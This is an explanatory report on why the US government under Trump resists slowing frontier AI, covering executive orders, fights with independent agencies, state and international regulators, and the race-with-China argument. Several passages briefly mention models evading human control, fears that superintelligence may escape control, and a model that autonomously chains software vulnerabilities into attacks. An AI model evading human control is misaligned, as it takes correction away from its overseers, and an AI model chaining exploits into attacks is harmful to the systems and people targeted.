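# Why governments resist slowing frontier AI: national security, economic growth and the White House's contest with regulators

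## What counts as regulating or slowing frontier AI, and who decides?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It can write, program and reason across many fields, whereas older systems did one job, such as reading X-rays. Examples include the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers train such a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, then test and adjust it before releasing it to customers. A rule can delay a model's development (training and refining it) without restricting its release (giving people access to it), or the reverse.

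Governments have reason to control frontier AI models, which can help an attacker break into computer networks or make a weapon. They also want the models for their own armies and economies. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, where President Donald Trump has opposed most binding rules on them since January 2025. How far the industry could be made to slow down therefore depends heavily on what the US president will accept.

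Officials have defined frontier models in two ways. In October 2023, President Joe Biden set a threshold based on the computing power used in training, which a company can estimate before training begins. In June 2026, Trump told security agencies in *Executive Order 14409* (2026) to set a classified threshold based on a model's skill at cyber operations. Agencies can measure skill only when there is a model to test, so this threshold suits checks before release better than limits on training.

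### Who can do what

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to the president's own officials. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction written for Congress, explains that an order has legal force only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the power to issue it. In the leading case, from 1952, President Harry Truman faced a steel strike during the Korean War and ordered his commerce secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued and the Supreme Court struck down the order. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had earlier rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson added the test that courts still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has kept silent, and weakest when the act goes against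 the will of Congress.

Presidents therefore cannot create a licensing law for AI companies by signing an order, but they can go further where an existing statute gives them the authority. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president give defence-related contracts priority and allocate materials for national defence. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat-packing plants running, and Biden invoked it in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs. The next president can generally revoke such orders.

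A dispute over vocabulary shows roughly how far a presidential order reaches. In late September 2026 Trump told all executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans, but the order gives the new term the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that most officials have complied. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would ignore the new one.

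Departments use powers that Congress has given them, under the president's direction. The Commerce Department runs many of the export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to give foreigners access to them. The military and the intelligence agencies are also large customers, so they can set terms for the companies they buy from. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against his policy on AI for national security.

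Congress gave independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, some autonomy from the president. Biden respected that autonomy in 2023 when he instructed ordinary departments but only "encouraged" the independent agencies to consider rules of their own.

Congress could require every developer in the country to test its models or obtain a licence, but it has passed no comprehensive AI law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists replacing voluntary testing with a federal requirement as an option for Congress, and mentions a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before release.

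The states have moved faster. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted more than 149 significant AI laws enacted since 2019 by at least 40 states, under governments of both parties. These laws bind companies unless federal law overrides, or preempts, them. Sehgal (2026) explained to Vermont's legislature in *AI Executive Order Presentation* that a federal regulation can preempt state law, but an executive order cannot do so directly. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws therefore repealed none of them and directed federal agencies to challenge them by other means.

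### A ladder of measures

People who argue about "regulating AI" often mean very different measures. The table lists the main ones roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Measure | What a company must do | Delays release? | Delays development? | Lowers the pace of development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report on its models, tests or safety plans | No | No | No, apart from the cost of paperwork |
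| Pre-release review | Let the government test a model before the public can use it | Yes, for the length of the review | No | Very little |
| Liability | Pay for harm that its models cause | Perhaps, if it tests for longer | Perhaps, if it holds back risky projects | Only if likely damages deter investment |
| Licensing | Obtain permission first | Yes, if the licence covers release | Yes, if the licence covers training | Yes, if licences are scarce |
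| Pause on training | Stop training large models for a period | Yes, for models not yet trained | Yes, by about the length of the pause | Not after the pause ends |
| Cap on training | Keep training below a fixed limit | Yes, for models above the limit | Yes | Yes, while the limit binds |

Any of these can be compulsory or voluntary, and in the United States the federal versions have mostly been voluntary. Compulsory disclosure comes from state laws. *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, cites statutes in California, Colorado, Texas and Utah as examples of laws that the White House might consider onerous. Audits, like disclosure, produce information, and they delay a model only if somebody has the power to hold it back because of what the auditor finds. In early December 2026 the White House announced that leading AI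 companies would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

Pre-release review takes time, but it happens after most of the work on the model is done. Trump's June 2026 order provides for voluntary government access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise customers to prepare for later public release as a result. The developer can keep training its next model during the review.

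Liability is the hardest measure to classify because it imposes no waiting period, and its effect depends on how much companies expect to owe in damages and how likely they think a court is to award them. Licensing varies just as widely, since a licence to sell a finished model has little in common with a licence to begin training one. Trump's order rules out both kinds of licence by denying any authority for a compulsory licensing or permitting scheme covering the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

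Among the strictest measures, a delay and a slower pace have different effects over time. Suppose developers would reach one milestone in 12 months and a second in 24. A six-month pause would delay both by six months, to 18 and 30 months. A cap that halved the pace would delay the first by 12 months and the second by 24, to 24 and 48 months. Senator Bernie Sanders sought a measure this strict in early December 2026, when he called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability.

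A measure counts as a substantial slowdown if it delays the development of frontier models by months or more, or lowers its pace. A six-month pause, a binding cap or a training licence that officials seldom granted would meet this definition, but disclosure and a 30-day review would not. A review that kept finished models off the market for a year is harder to classify, because it would formally delay only release but would also deprive the company of a year's income from the model, which helps pay for the next round of training. Most of what governments have done so far falls well short of a substantial slowdown, so a government can regulate AI a good deal without slowing its development much.

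### "Should not" and "will not"

People in this debate often conflate the claim that governments should not impose a substantial slowdown, because it would do more harm than good, with the prediction that they will not impose one. The first claim depends on the consequences of a slowdown: whether it would make accidents and misuse less likely, how much it would reduce growth and medical progress, and whether a rival country would use the time to overtake. The prediction depends on what people with power want and what they can get through a legislature.

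Predicting that the pause Sanders proposed will fail is different from judging it a bad policy, and either view could be right while the other is wrong. The pause might make the country much safer but still fail because the president vetoed it and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Or it might do nothing for safety and give a rival the lead, yet still pass Congress in the weeks after a frightening accident, with a president unwilling to block it.

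The claim that no government will slow frontier AI is connected to the claim that none should, since officials who believe a slowdown would be harmful are less likely to order one. But their belief is much stronger evidence of what they will do than that they are correct, so the first claim is not enough to establish the second.

### The starting point: 2023 and 2024

The Biden administration began with voluntary commitments. Levi and colleagues recount that in 2023 the leading developers promised the White House they would check how safe and secure their systems were before the public could use them.

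In October of that year Biden added a legal duty. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Commerce Department had to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a large general model that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts to make biological weapons, by automating cyberattacks or by evading human control. Companies had to report:

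- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to find flaws and dangerous abilities.

Until the department wrote a more exact definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that capacity, running continuously at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

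The 10^26 threshold became a symbol of heavy regulation, but a company that crossed it only had to file a report and could go on training. This was compulsory disclosure, the lowest rung of the ladder, though a statute could have made the same number a cap.

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute to test AI models. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Under agreements with NIST, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not include every frontier company and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

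Biden confirmed the institute's role in October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024). He made it the government's main point of contact for voluntary safety testing and told it to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. In the same memorandum, he made an early form of the argument that now dominates the other side of the debate, warning that without "responsible speed" the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". He also directed the government to help the domestic industry with computing facilities, energy and foreign talent. Biden, too, wanted American companies to stay ahead, and nothing in his programme amounted to a substantial slowdown.

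### What went and what stayed

Trump rescinded the October 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he signed an order telling agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. He did not replace the 2024 memorandum until June 2026, when the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called it outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

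On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he kept the centre within NIST, along with its voluntary agreements with developers and its role as the industry's main contact for testing.

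Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name, while Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis move from safety to secure innovation. Biden's and Lutnick's lists of duties give both views some support. Both lists include cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Biden had also named "system autonomy", meaning a model's ability to act without human direction, and had asked for attention to civil rights where appropriate. Lutnick left out both and gave the centre a new task, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

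By November 2026 CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News. The centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

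## Which regulators does the White House treat as rivals, and how does it act against them?

CAISI has little independence from the White House because it belongs to a department whose head the president can dismiss. Other bodies with power over AI companies were set up to answer to someone other than the president. Since January 2025 the White House has taken control of independent federal agencies, tried to override state AI laws, and resisted attempts by the European Union and the United Nations to set rules that would bind American companies.

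A rival regulator is one that an executive treats as a competitor for authority over the same decisions. Trump's officials do not use the word, so "rival" is an interpretation of their conduct. They justify acting against regulators by citing the race with foreign adversaries, the cost of complying with many sets of rules, and the principle that officials should answer to an elected president.

### Independent agencies

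Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive power" to the president. Supporters of the unitary executive theory conclude that everyone who exercises this power must answer to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss them.

The Supreme Court upheld a limit on the president's power to dismiss regulators in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although Congress allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The justices reasoned that the commission's work resembled that of a legislature and a court, so its members did not exercise executive power. For decades courts applied the ruling to other commissions too.

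Trump challenged this arrangement in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. Presidents since Ronald Reagan had required ordinary departments to submit important draft rules for White House review, but had exempted the independent agencies. Trump ended the exemption, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. He also told the agencies' heads to consult the White House on their priorities, and barred their staff from taking official legal positions that contradicted his own or the attorney general's. He argued that the order would make the agencies accountable to voters, who elect the president but not the commissioners.

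A month later he dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the administration did not accuse her of misconduct and told her only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities. She sued, and lower courts sided with her because *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled that precedent 6–3.

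The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but its reasoning applies much more widely, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding regulations, decides cases itself or sues in federal court. Dozens of commissions do these things, so the president can now probably fire their members without cause. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the protection against such firings for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule, and predicted "chaos" as lower courts worked out its limits.

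The February order and the ruling both affect who could regulate AI, though neither is about AI. If Congress created a commission to license frontier models, the president could very probably dismiss its commissioners at will, because they would be issuing permits and penalties to private companies. Congress could still make the commission harder for the president to control, for example by requiring a vote from a member of the minority party before it acted. Congress would find it difficult to take powers back from existing agencies because, as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted, a president would probably veto the attempt. Future presidents will inherit this new control, so one who wanted strict AI rules could use it to impose them.

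### The states

The White House cannot dismiss a governor, so its allies first asked Congress to override the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, then removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and hundreds of state legislators had opposed it, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC. By November, Republicans in Congress were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

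Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. In the text, which the Federal Register (2025) published, he described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argued that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win it. He made three complaints about the states:

- Fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups.
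- Some states make companies build ideological bias into their models.
- Some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce.

The president wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and his executive order gave officials several ways to restrain the states until Congress did so.

One method was litigation. Trump told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and a Justice Department memo of 9 January 2026 established it, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. LawAI, a legal research institute, identified two arguments the task force would probably use. The first is that state laws burden interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. The second is that existing federal regulations preempt state laws. Both arguments have weaknesses. In 2023 the Supreme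 Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers outside California. And there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with, partly because the administration has preferred not to write them.

Trump also used federal funding to put pressure on states. He told the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws any broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to examine whether they could attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law might keep a grant by signing a binding promise not to enforce the law while it received the money.

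Trump also enlisted two of the agencies he had been bringing under his control. He told the chairman of the FTC, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides a state law that makes a model alter "truthful outputs". He told the head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

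Officials were slow to carry out these instructions. The Commerce Department and the FTC missed their 11 March 2026 deadlines, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). By late April, Commerce had published neither its list of onerous laws nor its funding conditions. This also delayed the FCC, whose 90 days would run from the list's publication. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that about $20 billion in broadband money was still on hold on 30 June, when the official in charge of the programme promised Congress new guidance that summer. The hold gave states that hoped for a share reason to be cautious even before they knew the conditions.

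In March 2026 the White House also sent Congress the framework for national legislation promised in the order. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a plan. The order had ruled out asking Congress to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on most aspects of data centres, or on state governments' own use of AI. Meanwhile, White House officials were contacting legislators in Republican-led states to get AI bills changed, so the campaign extended beyond Democratic opponents.

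### The case against Colorado

In April 2026, the federal government made its first attempt under the order to have a court invalidate a state AI law. The Colorado law had little to do with frontier development. It required companies to disclose information and guard against discrimination if they made or used algorithms for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the case about two weeks later.

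In announcing the move, the Justice Department (2026) relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee rather than on interstate commerce or preemption. It objected that the law required companies to prevent even unintended disparities by race or sex, while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. Brett Shumate, a senior lawyer at the department, said that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security". He linked success in the AI race to removing barriers to innovation, but did not explain how a rule about mortgage algorithms would threaten security.

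Colorado backed down before the court could rule on the merits. Its attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a delay, arguing that legislators might soon change the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge agreed to protect companies from penalties until the court ruled on xAI's request to block the law. The legislature then passed a replacement that removed many of the disputed provisions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also gives companies 60 days to correct alleged violations before the state acts, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. The law firm expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too.

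The federal intervention probably added to the pressure on Colorado to repeal its law, but it was not the only cause. Colorado had already postponed the original law once, and its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had supported the moratorium in Congress. In July 2026, after the repeal, the administration issued a further proposal against state AI laws on ideological grounds and cited the repealed Colorado law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

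### The frontier laws of California and New York

The state laws most relevant to a slowdown are in California and New York. California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Its frontier law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish whistleblowers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

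New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law days after Trump's December order. It takes effect in January 2027, creates a state office to oversee companies and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's.

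Both laws mainly require disclosure. Neither requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, and no court appears to have blocked either. Their similarity also weakens the complaint about 50 conflicting regimes, at least for the few companies that train frontier models.

The state laws the White House has been fighting do not slow frontier AI. But preemption could still make a slowdown less likely by preventing states from imposing one. California is home to several of the leading developers, and its legislature could turn a reporting threshold into a licensing requirement or a cap more easily than Congress could.

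In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Federal law would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would probably cover the California and New York frontier laws, but many state rules on how employers or lenders use AI might survive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

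States were regulating AI more six months after the December order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, and at the end of November it was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

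### Foreign and international regulators

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's view of foreign regulation at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also complained that American companies were burdened by the EU's privacy law and its Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

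The EU can regulate American companies that sell to Europeans whether or not Washington agrees, so the administration has used trade and immigration powers to pressure it. In February 2025 Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations that burdened American companies. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. Most of this pressure concerned taxes, competition and online speech rather than frontier AI. The EU has since postponed parts of its AI Act, but European companies and governments wanted a delay for their own reasons.

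The administration has mainly had to refuse United Nations proposals, because the UN cannot license or inspect an American developer unless the United States gives it that power. On 22 September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "the responsible pacing of AI" and more safeguards. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that less than an hour later, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had urged binding safety measures before the meeting. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the United States and China did not support them.

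### Rivalry or something else?

The White House could oppose all these regulators without seeing them as rivals. The table lists the evidence we would expect if each of five explanations for this opposition were the main one.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Rivalry over authority | The White House opposes regulators it cannot direct, even when their rules are light, and keeps similar powers for itself |
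| A wish for uniform rules | It offers a national standard in place of state laws and will accept a demanding one |
| Sincere doubt about the risks | It opposes safety rules from every source, including its own departments |
| Industry influence | Its policy changes with what AI companies want |
| Ordinary presidential control | It directs federal agencies in every field, much as earlier presidents directed departments |

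AI policy explains little of how the White House treats independent agencies. In "Presidential Administration" (2001), Elena Kagan, who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and now sits on the Supreme Court, described how Clinton took charge of federal departments' work by sending them formal directives, reviewing their draft rules and announcing the results himself. She argued that this made government more effective and showed voters whom to hold responsible. Trump's February 2025 order follows the same logic, and it applied to agencies that regulate labour and energy as well as to those that might regulate AI. But Kagan accepted that Congress could shield some agencies from the president, and she joined Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter*. Her account also covers only the federal government, not California or Brussels, where a president has no managerial authority.

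A wish for uniform rules better explains the campaign against the states. Companies save money when they follow one rulebook, and Trump has asked Congress to write one. The 2025 moratorium fits this explanation less well, because it would have suspended state laws for ten years without replacing them with a national standard. The promise to spare state laws on child safety also fits less well, since it would leave companies with 50 sets of rules on that subject. That promise is hard to explain as rivalry too. A White House that simply wanted authority for itself would have little reason to leave child safety to the states unless it needed votes in Congress.

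Trump's speeches suggest that he doubts the gravest warnings about AI. At the UN he compared people who fear that AI will kill everyone with those who warned about global warming, and earlier that month he had called the existential threat a "hoax". We can't tell from speeches alone how far he believes this. Henry Hoffmann, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Trump had turned the issue into a nonissue and Guterres had turned it into a science-fiction film. Doubt about catastrophe would explain the opposition to international safety rules, but not to the Colorado law, which was about discrimination. Trump does take some dangers of AI seriously, and he signed his June 2026 order because of what new models can do in cyber operations.

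The companies have had both victories and defeats. The Justice Department took xAI's side in Colorado, and lighter state regulation would save every developer some money. But in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down, Trump rejected the idea even though OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk publicly supported it. Roytburg also notes that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which suggests that the government was not deferring to the company. Still, the industry has no single opinion for the White House to follow. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which profits when developers buy more of its chips, called Amodei's fears overblown.

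The best evidence of rivalry is that the White House has sought some of the same powers it opposes others having. California makes developers disclose how they manage risk, and Trump told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override such laws. In the message that dismissed Amodei's fears, he boasted that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He rejected international oversight at the UN in the same week he was due to discuss AI with China's president, Xi Jinping. Trump can conduct such talks himself, but he would have to share control with an international regulator.

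The strongest evidence against the idea that the White House treats other regulators as rivals is that Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers on his first day in office. No state or foreign government had an equivalent, and a president trying to gather authority would have kept it, perhaps under a new name. Trump's AI policy in 2025 looked more like a general dislike of regulation. The rivalry explanation fits better from 2026, once models with serious cyber abilities had given the White House a reason to want control.

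Rivalry with regulators explains only part of what the White House has done, and Trump would oppose cumbersome regulation even if every rival disappeared. The rivalry is most useful for predicting how officials will respond to a new proposal. Because they care who holds the authority as well as how burdensome a rule is, a pre-release test controlled by a federal department has a better chance than the same test under a California agency or a UN panel. A substantial slowdown would face both objections unless the White House itself decided that it needed one.

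## What is the national-security case against a slowdown?

One reason Trump's officials give for refusing to slow the AI industry is that China would use the time to catch up. The security argument is that slowing American AI companies would endanger the country by letting a rival state take the lead. A country's lead is how many months its best models are ahead of another country's.

At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

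1. Frontier AI will give decisive military and economic power to the country that leads in it.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. China would not slow down if America did.
4. A substantial American slowdown would therefore cost the United States its lead.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks of developing AI quickly.

If all five premises are true, the United States should not impose a substantial slowdown. The premises do not have to be certain, but each has to be reasonably likely. A general who saw a one-in-four chance that AI would decide the next war might still think it reckless to come second in developing it. But a six-month pause would do little harm to the American lead if China were five years behind, and none if China paused as well.

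### Who makes the argument

Trump summarized the case on social media on 21 September 2026, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and naming China as the main threat, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). His administration had made the case at greater length in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which described a race for global dominance and expected the leading country to set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan told agencies to remove rules that hindered the industry, but it also called for government tests of frontier models and tighter enforcement of chip export controls.

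Vice President Vance has focused on what China would do. In Paris he warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). When a New York Times interviewer asked him three months later whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. Vance was voicing a worry, but the argument against a slowdown depends on the stronger claim that China would carry on.

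David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House "AI czar", put the American lead in AI at only six to nine months in June 2026 and warned that overregulation could lose it, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

AI companies have made similar arguments. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He suspects the argument persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. That may explain its popularity, but it does not show that any of its premises are false.

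Some people who make the argument fear AI more than many of its critics do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and produce superintelligence soon afterwards, and he thought humans might fail to control it. He still wanted the United States well ahead, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to make its systems safe, while a country only weeks ahead would have to rush.

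Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, takes much the same position. The company wanted the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It feared that in a closer race, developers would skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to require them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the restrictions it proposed. But Amodei called for a slowdown only four months later, so a person can accept most of the five premises and still want one.

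Aschenbrenner and Anthropic see a lead partly as time that can be used for safety work, and in their view a government that never used any of it that way would be wasting it. The larger question of whether winning the race would make a country safer bears mainly on the last premise. The premises about the lead itself are easier to test.

### What a lead in models is worth

The first premise is that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win "the 21st century". AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* quotes this view from Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity executive.

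Anthropic gives a more concrete example, its Mythos Preview model, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and that month the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. Even a few months can matter in cyber operations, because they determine whether attackers or defenders use a new tool first.

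In other areas, national power depends less on having the best models. Anthropic itself says that talk of a "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster in its economy and security services. The researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. During a slowdown at the frontier, American companies and armed forces could still make better use of the models they already have.

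Abiri argues that a lead of only months is not worth giving up lasting safety rules to protect. Sacks drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that a small lead leaves little room for delay. Who is right depends largely on whether a small lead can grow. If the best models speed up AI research enough, a country six months ahead could pull away and stay ahead, as Anthropic expects. Otherwise, China will keep matching each American model some months later. AI already does a growing share of AI research, which makes Anthropic's view more plausible than it was in 2024, but Chinese developers have so far kept up.

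### How far behind is China?

CAISI (2026) published one of the clearest methods when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The method, borrowed from educational testing, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises as the model improves.

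CAISI scored 35 models on a single scale fitted to their results on 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. It then drew trend lines through the scores of the best American and Chinese models by release date. The Chinese line trailed the American one by about eight months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times those of DeepSeek's model.

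Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index in a similar way. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used Epoch's method to place Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. He also tried the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to everyday office and programming tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, another blogger, thezvi, relied on his own judgement of the model.

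| Source | Comparison | Estimated American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Sacks, June 2026 | Estimate in an interview | 6 to 9 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, by Epoch's method | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
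| thezvi, July 2026 | Kimi K3, by judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

Sacks's range fitted the best estimates available when he gave it. Kimi K3 appeared five weeks later and shook American confidence. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that policymakers had been reassured by estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up.

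DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro only about two months behind, and much of the disagreement with CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of difficult science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5. But on a private CAISI test that asks models to rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, but not to questions they have never seen. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more credible than the company's.

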